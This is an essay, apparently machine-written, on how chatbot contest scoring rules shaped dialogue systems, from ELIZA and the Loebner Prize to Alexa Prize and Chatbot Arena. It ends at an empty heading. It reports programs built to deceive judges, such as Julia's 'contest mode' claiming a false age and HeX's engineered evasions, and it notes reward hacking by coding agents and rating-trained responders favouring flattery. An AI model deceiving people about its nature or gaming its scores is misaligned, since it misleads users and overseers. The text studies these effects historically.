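# How chatbot competitions' scoring rules shaped the behavior of dialogue systems

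## Chatbot contests and the ways they are scored

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Organizers have run public contests for chatbots since 1991, and every contest has needed a way to choose a winner based on the conversations. Judges for the Loebner Prize, which ran until 2019, decided which program seemed most human. Amazon asked users of its voice assistant, Alexa, for star ratings. Researchers have compared chatbots' replies, word by word, with replies that people wrote, and the website Chatbot Arena collects visitors' votes between two anonymous systems. A contest's scoring rule specifies who judges, for how long, what question they answer, and how the organizers combine the answers.

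Contestants who want to win have a reason to design their chatbots around the scoring rules. Several familiar chatbot habits, such as changing the subject, answering a question with a question or posing as a teenager, seem suited to winning. It is harder to show that the rules produced these habits, partly because some existed before the first contest.

### ELIZA and Turing's game

The standard example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s and described in enough detail to copy (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outrank others. It uses commas and periods to isolate a single phrase and discards the rest. Each keyword has templates for splitting a phrase and recipes for building a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", the template (0 YOU 0 ME) splits the sentence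 into four parts, where each 0 stands for any number of words. The recipe WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU then inserts the third part, "hate", to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other words in that position the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a content-free remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. A dozen exchanges later the user types only "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. Such counter-questions and content-free remarks are deflections, which are replies that avoid what the other person asked or said. Weizenbaum gave the program the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist can deflect without seeming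 ignorant. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a purpose in asking, not that the doctor knows nothing about boats. A user who makes the same assumption about the program attributes to it an intelligence it lacks.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging a machine by whether people take it for a person. He began with a parlor game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Tests of this kind are called imitation tests. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, the judge has to tell a program from a person. Contest organizers use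 the term "confederates" for the humans who chat with the judges alongside the programs.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programs would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since taken this to mean that a program passes the test if it fools 30 percent of judges. Turing offered the figure only as a prediction, but the standard in his test was the interrogator's error rate in the game between the man and the woman.

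Turing assumed that a machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. He said he did not intend to investigate the theory of the game, though it bears on how later contestants played. Yet his first sample answer evades the interrogator's request. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the respondent says, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." That answer would serve a program well whether or not it could write sonnets.

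Turing's date passed without such a program, but language models have now far exceeded his forecast. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then picked which one was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a baseline, 23 percent of the time, only seven points short of Turing's figure, and GPT-4o, another baseline, 21 percent of the time. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test does not measure general conversational ability.

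In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) let the games run longer than in earlier tests, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and the researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But they tested the older GPT-4, so time may not account for the whole difference.

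### Five kinds of score

Judges in an imitation test can score humanness by deciding whether each participant is a human or a machine, or by ranking the programs from least to most human. A ranking always produces a winner, even when judges would identify every program as a machine. An annual prize needs a winner, so the judges at the first Loebner contest in 1991 ranked everyone they talked to.

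Amazon chose user satisfaction ratings over a Turing test for its Alexa Prize, a competition between university teams (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018, *Conversational AI*). Users didn't have to guess whether they were talking to a machine, because they already knew they were talking to a "socialbot", Amazon's term for a chatbot built for open-ended social conversation. At the end, they heard the question "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and answered with one to five stars, which the organizers averaged.

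Organizers can measure conversation length without asking anyone a question. They count minutes or turns, on the theory that bored people leave. The Alexa Prize teams had a target of twenty minutes. Scores based on how long or how often people keep talking are called engagement metrics. Their weakness is that they also rise when a user repeats a question five times because the program keeps misunderstanding it.

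A match to a reference reply takes the human judge out of the scoring. The organizers start from a conversation between two people, hide one person's reply, and compare the program's output with it. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, used a word-overlap score called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the program's reply that also occur in the human's reply, and R is the share of words in the human's reply that also occur in the program's. Suppose someone asks about pets and the human answers "I have two dogs at home". The reply "I have a cat at home" shares four of its six words with that answer, so P, R and F1 are all two thirds. The reply "Yes, a beagle" scores zero because it shares no words with the human's answer. Dinan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which falls as the program assigns higher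 probability to the words the human used, and hits@1, the share of cases in which the program picks the human's reply out of twenty candidates.

In a pairwise vote, a person sees two replies, or talks to two systems, and picks the better one. This is easier than giving a rating because nobody has to decide what three stars means. Organizers can compute a ranking from many such votes, much as chess federations rank players from wins and losses.

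The main contests used these scores in different mixtures.

| Contest | Dates | Who judged | What the score measured | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize | 1991–2019 | Mostly small panels of judges; the public in 2019 | How human each program seemed | $1,500 in 1991, a few thousand dollars in later years; $100,000 on offer for a full Turing test, with no winner |
| Alexa Prize | 2016–2023 | Alexa users, with panels for the finals | Satisfaction from one to five stars; conversation length | A $2.5 million competition in its first round |
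| ConvAI and ConvAI2 | 2017 and 2018 | Volunteers in 2017; automatic measures, then paid crowdworkers, in 2018 | Quality of the conversation; match to a human reply; enjoyment from one to four | In 2018, $20,000 in funding for crowdwork and $5,000 in computing credit |
| Chatbot Arena | Since 2023 | Visitors to a website | Which of two replies is better | No cash prize; a place on a public leaderboard |

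Hobbyists also had smaller contests. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) mentions the Chatterbox Challenge and the Chatbot Battles of 2012, whose organizers relied on their own interpretations of the Turing test.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

These numbers only approximate what the organizers wanted. Amazon, for example, wanted conversations that were coherent, relevant and interesting. A star rating is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for those qualities. The usual problem with proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* attributes the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

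These slogans are too loose to test. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Suppose an organizer keeps only the entrants who score above some threshold. If the score is quality plus random noise, the winners will be good, but they will also be lucky. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an entrant who scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in quality. This happens even if nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

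In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not far outside it. A ten-minute chat is probably better than a two-minute one, but a three-hour chat is not necessarily better still. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

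Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect it. A contest has such parties by design, since the organizers want good conversation and the entrants want to win. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same Goodhart categories to AI agents that write software, and classifies 2,243 recorded runs in which hollow code satisfied an automatic checker as extremal Goodhart.

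### How a rule could change behavior, and how one could tell

A scoring rule can shape a chatbot's behavior in three ways: designers can exploit the rule, the rule can determine who enters and who wins, or developers can train the system on the score. Showing that each has happened requires different evidence.

The most familiar way for a scoring rule to shape a system is exploitation, in which designers work out what earns points and build that. The best evidence of it is what designers write about their own choices. In *Human-Computer Conversation*, Wilks and Catizone explain that their 1997 Loebner winner rested on a hunch about control. If the program said enough to keep the judge playing along, the judge would have less opportunity to ask the questions that would expose it. Such an account nearly settles what the designers intended, but it does not show whether the trick won them the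 prize, and winners have some reason to make a victory sound planned.

If judges prefer evasive programs, those programs will win more often, even if no contestant set out to exploit the preference. Detecting this kind of selection requires transcripts from the losers as well as the winners. If both groups deflect equally often, the judges were not choosing on that basis. If the winners deflect more, the judges may have favored deflection, or they may have liked something else about the winners. A scoring rule also affects who enters. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, noted that the first Loebner entrants were almost all amateurs, and attributed the shortage of AI researchers to their realization that working to win the prize would not further the field.

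When developers train a system on the score, an optimization procedure adjusts the program toward whatever raises it, so the system can learn a trick that no person has noticed. Ram and colleagues report that some teams in the 2017 Alexa Prize already did a version of this, using customers' ratings to train the component that chose among candidate replies. Such a component could learn to favor long or flattering answers without anyone on the team deciding that it should. Decisive evidence would come from training the same system with and without the score and comparing the results. Contests seldom provide this comparison because every team enters a different system.

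Rule changes are the closest thing the contests have to an experiment. If organizers lift a restriction on topics and the next year's entrants behave differently, the rule change may be the reason. But entrants, judges and computers also change from year to year. Transcripts alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show what a program did but not why.

### The case that the rules did not matter

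A simpler and well-supported explanation for the early record is that chatbots deflected because nobody could build anything better. ELIZA was deflecting 25 years before the first contest. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, to model the illness and not to win a prize. According to Wilks and Catizone, PARRY worked by matching the user's words against some 6,000 patterns. Its misunderstandings passed for symptoms, and psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients could not tell which was which. Shieber connects this result with how often real paranoid patients are unresponsive or give replies that do not follow from what came before.

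The more ambitious programs of that decade were too limited and fragile to be an alternative. Wilks and Catizone recall systems that reasoned about blocks on a table or the assembly of a pump, with vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and that could fail if one word was out of place. Their designers never opened them to the public. Wilks and Catizone also judged the web chatbots of the late 1990s to be far worse than the Loebner winners, which would be surprising if the contests had been holding chatbots back.

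Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If programs deflected only because the technology was weak, deflection should have been about as common outside the contests as inside them, and it should have faded as programs improved, whatever the rule. If the rules mattered, behavior should have changed when organizers changed a rule and the technology stayed the same, and some of the tricks should have persisted after programs no longer needed them. Both explanations could be partly right, since anyone could copy ELIZA's method and a contest could keep it in use long after better methods existed.

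Recent imitation tests bear on whether the tricks persist after chatbots no longer need them. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models in Jones and Bergen's study, published in PNAS in May 2026, were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished AI assistants. Weak technology cannot explain this, because GPT-4.5 does not have to hide an inability to converse.

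## The first Loebner contests, 1991 to 1994: restricted topics and rankings of humanness

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, required that the contest named after him take place every year and award a prize each time. A committee that included Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Willard Van Orman Quine decided the rest. The psychologist Robert Epstein organized the event. After almost two years of planning, the first contest took place on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston.

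The committee knew that no program of the day could pass Turing's test, so it set an easier one. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes two restrictions. Each conversation had a single topic, which the program's author or the human confederate chose in advance, and the judges had to stick to it. They also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

The committee and the referees had trouble defining which questions judges could ask. They tried asking whether a judge might put the question to a stranger in the next seat on an airplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask about its zoos but not whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket. It sounded odd to ask whether Washington had many marmosets but fine to ask whether the Washington zoo did, although one referee thought the zoo question was no longer about the city.

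The committee interviewed people who had answered a newspaper job advertisement that listed few requirements beyond typing, and chose ten judges with no special knowledge of computer science. Each judge was supposed to spend about fifteen minutes with each of ten agents, six programs and four people. But three of the computers rented for the human participants failed to connect, and after nearly two hours of repairs the committee started with only two humans. It also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines.

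In three exchanges that Shieber prints between a judge and the winning program, the replies are time-stamped 61 to 85 seconds after the judge's messages. At that pace, a judge would see about six replies in the seven minutes before moving on.

### A ranking and a line

Each judge filled in a form listing the terminals' letters from least to most human, then drew one line across the list to separate the supposed machines from the supposed people. The ranking decided the prize. The committee collected the line only for information, but newspapers reported the number that came from it.

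Accounts differ on how the committee combined the rankings. Shieber writes that the program with the highest average rank won. Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, writes that the highest median rank won, and cites a 1992 article by Epstein. The median is more likely, since that version goes back to Epstein, who ran the contest, and people often use "average" loosely.

The choice between median and mean matters when a program divides the judges. Suppose ten judges rank eight contestants from 1 (least human) to 8 (most human). Six judges give program A a 7 and the other four give it a 1, so its median rank is 7 and its mean rank is 4.6. Every judge gives program B a 5, so its median and mean are both 5. A beats B on the median but loses on the mean. Under a median rule, an entrant can look absurd to four judges without hurting its score if it convinces the other six.

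Hutchens also writes that a program had to have a higher median rank than at least one of the humans to win the $100,000 grand prize. A program could meet that condition because one confederate had done badly. No program could have won the prize this way in 1991 if, as Discover (1992) reported, the committee was keeping the $100,000 for a later test without restrictions.

The line had a flaw, which Shieber pointed out. The committee had told the judges that at least two agents were human and at least two were programs. Let *h* be the number of humans a judge took for machines, *p* the number of programs the judge took for humans, and *k* the number of agents on the human side of the line. With only two humans present,

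k = (2 − h) + p, and so p = h + (k − 2).

A judge who followed the instructions put at least two agents on the human side, so *k* − 2 was never negative and *p* was at least as large as *h*. Any such judge who took a human for a machine therefore also took a program for a human, but a judge could take a program for a human and still be right about both people. With the four confederates in the original plan, a judge could have put just two agents on the human side, both of them human, and been wrong about the other two people without taking any program for a human.

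Epstein replied that the effect was small. Two judges had ignored the instruction and drawn the line after a single entry. Three of the five judges who took the winning program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the confederates. He wrote that only two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer, and that the instructions could have forced a judge to mistake a computer for a person in only two cases. Shieber answered that this was his point, since he had claimed only one or two extra errors.

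Epstein's remark about the two disobedient judges helps his case more than he or Shieber suggests. Each of these judges put only one agent on the human side, so each must have called at least one of the two humans a machine, and the instructions did not force either judge to put a program there instead. Shieber counts three mistakes about humans in all, so at most one of them could have forced a mistake about a program.

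### Whimsical conversation

On average, the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs. They mistook a program for a person in eight of their sixty verdicts on programs, or 13 percent. Five of those eight mistakes involved Joseph Weintraub's program, which won the prize. Even if the flaw in the form caused two of the five, the remaining three were more than any other program received.

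The other entrants chose topics such as Burgundy wines, dry martinis and second-grade schoolwork. Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", which is a manner of talking rather than a subject. His program was PC Therapist, which he also sold commercially. Hutchens could find no description of how it worked, but he concluded from transcripts that it was probably just a derivative of ELIZA. It often garbled the judges' words when it repeated them.

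One judge said that it had been a long day, the weather was unpleasant and a joke might help. The program replied with a stock line, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then asked why the judge needed to say that he was ready for some fun, and ended with a long groan. When the judge complained that the program was making things difficult, it swapped the pronouns and asked what made him think it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" It also wrote "I am, therfore [sic] I compute".

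A program that talked this way about Burgundy would have failed at its topic, but when the topic was whimsy, the same replies counted as whimsical conversation. A judge could credit the program whenever a reply happened to fit. Shieber called the entry unfalsifiable and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

The ban on trickery ruled out the obvious ways to expose a program. At the press conference after the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it was against the rules. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

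The judges could also penalize a person for answering well. Cynthia Clay, the confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, was asked why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and steered the conversation back to the plays. Three judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, was rated the most human agent overall, though one judge ranked two programs above her.

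After half the judges mistook Weintraub's program for a person, he advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test. Dennett threatened to sue on behalf of the committee, and Weintraub apparently stopped.

In December 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on an ordinary topic, "men vs. women". He had only two rival programs, which made the win easier, but it suggests that his success didn't depend entirely on choosing a topic that excused non sequiturs. He won a third time in 1993.

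### PARRY's precedent

Shieber called Weintraub's approach "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's simulated patient. It involves choosing a character for whom bad answers are normal. Shieber saw the same approach in the 1991 program that posed as a seven-year-old, since most people would give a child the benefit of the doubt.

PARRY was more complex than that comparison suggests. Hutchens describes one module that analyzed the interviewer's input and another that assessed the state of the interview and picked a response to suit the program's simulated intentions. The program tracked the conversation and its own simulated state of mind, and provocation made its later replies angrier. It also introduced new subjects. In a sample interview that Hutchens reprints, it asks the doctor whether he knows anything about bookies, then complains that one failed to pay.

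Even so, Colby could not rely on those mechanisms alone in PARRY. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* reports that a 1994 paper by Mauldin, another Loebner entrant, listed three tricks the program used. It admitted ignorance ("I don't get you"), changed the subject, and introduced small stories about the Mafia. The stories were the most effective, because an interviewer who followed up on one would ask about something for which Colby had prepared answers.

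The Loebner judges could ask questions, though the rules barred the most revealing ones. The psychiatrists who failed to pick out PARRY had only read interviews conducted by other psychiatrists, so they could not ask questions to settle their doubts. Weizenbaum mocked the PARRY experiment by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which never responded and could be run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

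In defending PARRY, Colby claimed less than the psychiatrists' results might have allowed. He wrote that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew so little.

He entered the 1991 contest himself, with a program that Hutchens describes as a variation on PARRY. Its topic was dissatisfaction in relationships. Two judges thought it was human, while five thought Weintraub's program was. Shieber saw ELIZA's tricks in all six programs, so the gap is consistent with the idea that the judges' tolerance for nonsense depended on the topic. But this is only one comparison, and the two programs differed in other ways.

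### Julia's contest mode

The best evidence that the contest changed how anyone built a program comes from Julia, which Mauldin entered in 1991 on small talk and in 1992 on hockey. The evidence so far doesn't show such a change, because PARRY's tricks were already twenty years old.

Julia spent most of its time in MUDs, text-based online worlds where players explore rooms and message one another. It mapped the rooms, gave directions and kept track of who had been around. In *What's an Agent, Anyway?*, Foner quotes a message in which Mauldin explains that being useful sometimes meant giving up the appearance of being human. During the 1991 contest, a judge asked Julia's age and it truthfully answered 1 year and 10 months, which Mauldin called "a real give away".

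He then added a "contest mode" that switched off some of the helpful answers. In a test the following year, Julia gave its age as 2 years and 6 months with contest mode off, and 21 years and 6 months with it on.

The two answers came from the same program on the same evening, so weak technology can't explain the difference between them. Mauldin also explained why he had made the change. But there is no evidence that it helped, because nobody had the same judges test Julia with the mode on and off.

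Julia used most of its evasions outside contest mode too, and players met them every day. *A peek at Julia's implementation*, also by Foner, shows that the program's pattern matching was not much more complicated than ELIZA's. Julia was skillful because Mauldin had listed so thoroughly what people were likely to type. Code that Julia shared with a related program, Colin, contains 24 patterns just for recognizing a question or remark about being a robot. Any match triggered an equivocal answer, picked more or less at random.

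When nothing matched, Julia might claim that the last message had scrolled off its screen, or talk about hockey. When asked what it was carrying, it answered that it followed the Pittsburgh Penguins. These tricks closely resemble those Mauldin had listed in PARRY, except that PARRY talked about the Mafia instead of hockey. He also gave Julia typing delays and errors, which mattered because the judges could watch the messages appear as if someone were typing them.

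Julia also talked about hockey outside the contest. Foner interviewed a player called Lara, who had met Julia a few days earlier without knowing it was a program. Julia kept returning to hockey and twice asked Lara whether she was a fan, but could not say what the Stanley Cup was. Lara began to avoid Julia. Foner suggests that trying to make Julia seem human had made it less useful, because Lara took it for a boring person and never discovered what else it could do. Mauldin may have had other reasons for writing so much about hockey, but he had named it as Julia's contest topic, and in one logged conversation the program said hockey was its topic.

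### Whalen's answer to the same rules

The committee kept the restrictions for three more years. Education Week (1993) reported that topics at one of the later contests included abortion, custom cars, martial arts and pets, and that referees walked around the room to keep the judges on topic.

In 1994 Thomas Whalen won under these rules with TIPS, a very different sort of program that searched a store of information on one subject to answer questions typed in ordinary English. Hutchens thought a restricted contest suited it perfectly. If judges may ask only about one subject, an author can foresee many of their questions and write sensible answers.

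Whalen refused to use non sequiturs and believed this was why he kept finishing behind Weintraub. He still won in 1994, which suggests that the restricted rules rewarded more than nonsense. They rewarded anyone who could narrow what the judges were likely to say. Whalen did this by preparing a subject well, and Weintraub did it by choosing a topic about which no answer could be wrong. Only Weintraub's method still worked the next year, when the topics were open and he beat Whalen again.

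### Springs and airfoils

Shieber thought the contest had more fundamental problems than its rules about topics. He argued that restricting the subject of a conversation does not make conversation an easier kind of task. He compared it to building a calculating machine that only has to multiply even numbers, which would be no simpler to design. Withdrawing money from a bank account is a limited task that a program can be good or bad at, but chatting about finance can draw on almost anything a person knows.

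He then asked when a technology prize works, using human-powered flight as his example. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure eight, and a team won the prize in 1977. Kremer's purpose was clear, since nobody was then trying to build such aircraft, and the necessary science already existed. A Paris newspaper had once offered a prize for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, which nobody ever collected. At the time, a winning flight in another contest covered one meter.

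Shieber imagined an annual "da Vinci prize", founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, too soon for anyone to invent the airfoil, so every sensible contestant builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Shieber aimed this last detail at Epstein, who had said after the 1991 contest that little progress had been made since ELIZA.

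The parable is about Loebner's two demands, that the prize be held every year and that someone always win, more than the committee's restrictions. A prize that must be awarded goes to the best entry even if it is poor, and a contestant with a year to prepare will improve a known trick before starting on a basic problem. Shieber also gave a real example, the Message Understanding Conferences, in which researchers sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA competed to extract information from text. Over several years the entrants had moved toward keyword spotting and template matching, because those methods did better on the restricted task. Since this had happened to professionals with a carefully designed test, Shieber did not expect new rules to fix the Loebner Prize. He wanted a committee to give the money, in years when someone deserved it, for research that might eventually lead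 to a program that could pass the Turing test.

Loebner's reply, *why a loebner prize*, defends both of his demands. He argued that contestants would enter only if they could depend on a prize and were competing against one another rather than against someone's idea of a perfect program. In answer to the point about time, he said that an annual contest would let people work toward distant goals and still have something to win along the way. Primitive winners did not worry him, because their faults would encourage others to enter.

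Loebner responded to the point about springs by arguing that research often helps in areas other than the one it was aimed at. He cited Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside. If people had tried hard to fly with springs, Loebner wrote, they might have understood stress and strain sooner, and Mozart would have had a more comfortable ride.

That may be true, but no result could count against it. Loebner's claim about primitive winners was easier to check, and the early evidence went against it. The number of programs fell from six in 1991 to three in 1992, and the 1991 winner won again. Whalen's victory in 1994 is better evidence for Loebner, because Whalen had not just refined existing tricks.

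Loebner had a stronger case for his main purpose, which was to get people to hold a Turing test at all. Philosophers had argued about the test for forty years, and he thought nobody had ever formally tried it. Many of its practical problems, such as how to rank several programs or what to tell the judges, became clear only when a committee had to run one.

Dennett chaired the committee whose rules openly limited what judges could ask, although he had warned in 1985 that tacit limits of this kind lead people to overestimate programs drastically. He told Shieber that the contest would teach little about AI for a long time, but might teach something about social psychology. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test.

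Dennett's remedy was to make programs pass qualifying tests of language understanding. This would have changed who could win, since a program that repeated a judge's sentences in garbled form would have had trouble qualifying. Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett resigned. Loebner also disliked the restricted topics. In a 2003 letter to Salon, he called them a "horrible rule" and noted that the contest had dropped it.

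## Open-topic Loebner contests, 1995 to 2007: evasive and rude replies

In 1995 the organizers of the Loebner Prize dropped the restricted topics. Judges could now talk about anything and try to trick the programs, even by typing gibberish, the test Weintraub had suggested for exposing his own program in 1991. Hutchens, who entered the contest in 1996, writes that the programs did considerably worse than before.

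The judges had changed too. In 1991 they had no special knowledge of computer science, but in 1995 they all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. The drop in performance therefore doesn't show how much the old restrictions had protected the programs. Each change probably increased the other's effect, since expert judges were more likely to think of tricks that the old rules would have forbidden.

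Salon's *Machine Language*, written by the only confederate in the 1996 contest, describes how five judges ranked her and five programs from one (most human) to six. Loebner had changed the rules for the $100,000 grand prize to require the winner to handle sound and images. Hutchens thought that this was far beyond any existing program and that it removed the main incentive to enter. In practice, contestants were competing for about $2,000.

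### Weintraub against Whalen

Weintraub won again in 1995, ahead of Whalen, the 1994 winner. Preparing one subject well was no longer enough, so Whalen had invented a character whose life would keep the conversation narrow. The character was a barely literate night cleaner at an Ontario university, so nobody could expect him to know about books, newspapers or prime-time television. He also had a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio from a lab. Whalen had written answers to questions about the theft and hoped judges would ask them.

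In a conversation that Hutchens reprints, this works for a while. The cleaner complains of a bad stomach and trouble at work. When the judge asks whether he is taking Pepto, the program apparently reacts to the word "taking" and replies that it never stole anything, which sounds like a man with a grievance. It then swears at the judge. When the judge objects, it replies only "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me". It can say where the cleaner works, but it prints "What?" when asked whose office he cleans.

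Weintraub's PC Therapist had no story. It told one judge that it thought the judge was cute, and the judge called it a sexist pig. When the judge asked who the blues singer Muddy Waters was, it joked about people who drink only water. The judge asked what that meant, and it replied with a proverb. The judge also wrote, "Daniel, I know it is you," which may have been a joke or may mean the judge suspected that a person was typing.

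This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in the contest's early years. Neither program could answer most of what the judges typed. When stuck, Whalen's program usually admitted it and Weintraub's changed the subject, and Weintraub's won. Whalen wrote an essay about the defeat, from which Hutchens took four lessons:

- Strangers usually work through a limited set of topics in a fairly predictable order, such as names, where they live and the weather. Judges were trying to spot a machine, so they typed things that nobody would say to a stranger.
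- Judges rarely took up a subject that the program offered. They preferred their own.
- Judges agreed that Whalen's program had the best-defined personality, but they did not count that as a sign of intelligence.
- Judges were less tolerant of "I don't know" than of a non sequitur.

The last lesson matters most because it means that the judges penalized the more honest reply. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation may explain why. He argued that people assume the other person is cooperating, and so is trying to be relevant, truthful, clear and informative enough. When a reply seems irrelevant, they look for a meaning that would make it relevant. Judges could therefore look for a meaning in a non sequitur, but "I don't know" gave them nothing to interpret.

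Still, irrelevance is unlikely to be a good policy in general. In the contests, a non sequitur may only have been better than a reply like "Huh?" Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, used data from the Loebner contests to study how breaking Grice's rules affected programs' success at imitating people. They argue that modeling cooperation will be the hardest part of building a good conversational program.

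A small panel can also produce a clear winner by luck. If five judges compare two equally convincing programs and each picks at random, all five will agree in 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, of contests, and at least four will agree in 37.5 percent. The result also depends on who the judges are. In 1997, one judge asked every program whether it had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic, while the Salon writer, now a judge herself, did not want to trick any of them and grew fond of one that talked about a "long-term conversation".

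The main problem with comparing Weintraub's and Whalen's programs is that they differed in many ways. Weintraub's PC Therapist flirted and told jokes, while Whalen's cleaner was surly and knew very little. Isolating the effect of "I don't know" would have required entering the cleaner twice, once with non sequiturs in place of the admissions of ignorance, and nobody did this. Luck is a lesser problem, since Weintraub had beaten Whalen in other years. Whalen's own explanation, that he lost because of his scruples, was also flattering to him.

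### HeX, the program written in a month

Hutchens won in 1996 with a program called HeX, which he had written to embarrass the contest. He gave himself from February 1 to February 29 to build it, though he had already written its most complicated component. He reasoned that if a month's work could beat programs that other people had been developing for years, something was wrong with the contest's structure.

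Hutchens began by collecting the transcripts of all the earlier contests. The judges were fairly predictable. They nearly always ended a question with a question mark, and most of their questions began with a word such as "what" or "where" and were about either the judge or the program. The clearest sign of a program was that it repeated itself word for word. Hutchens noticed that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. He decided that HeX would never repeat itself and would avoid short answers.

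HeX handled the judge's message one sentence at a time and tried a series of modules in a fixed order:

1. It searched for keywords and looked up a stock reply, skipping any that it had already used.
2. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as arithmetic questions and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. If there was no trick, it generated a sentence of babble, and used it only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
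4. If the babble failed, it rearranged the judge's own sentence into a reply, using one of several hundred templates.
5. Once it had a reply, it sometimes added a new subject, always one for which Hutchens had written answers.
6. If the judge typed nothing, it joked about the silence.
7. If it still had no reply, it accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
8. If it had run out of accusations, it printed whatever babble it could generate.

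The babble came from MegaHAL, which Hutchens also entered separately for fun, expecting it to finish last. MegaHAL chose each word based on the two words before it. Hutchens trained it on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, and it recorded which words followed each pair and how often. After "the cat" it might pick "sat", then look up what had followed "cat sat". This made short stretches sound like English but gave the sentence no overall meaning. To make the output seem relevant, Hutchens programmed MegaHAL to favor sentences containing keywords from the user's message.

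The fourth step complicates Whalen's lesson. In Hutchens's example, HeX would answer "What is a glooble?" with "I don't know what a glooble is". This is a direct admission of ignorance, though Hutchens calls it a non sequitur, and Whalen's judges had supposedly disliked such answers. It is longer than Whalen's version and uses the judge's own word. Perhaps the judges had objected to curt, repetitive answers more than to ignorance.

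HeX is strong evidence that a contestant exploited the scoring rule, because Hutchens explained what he had found in the transcripts and which parts of the program he had built in response. He also had less opportunity for hindsight than most winners, because he had drafted his paper by April 1996, and it treats the contest as still to come. Earlier programs had repeated themselves because they had little to say. HeX had hundreds of templates and a record of the replies it had used, so it could hide the same problem without understanding any more than they did.

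It is less clear why HeX won the prize. Nobody tested it with and without each module, so the trick detector may have mattered a great deal or not at all. If the judges had ranked the programs at random, HeX would have had a one-in-five chance of winning.

Hutchens thought the contest would never attract serious research. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was a harsher critic and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop holding it. Loebner replied that the contest would end when someone won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100 and was therefore a co-sponsor.

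### Rude people and rude programs

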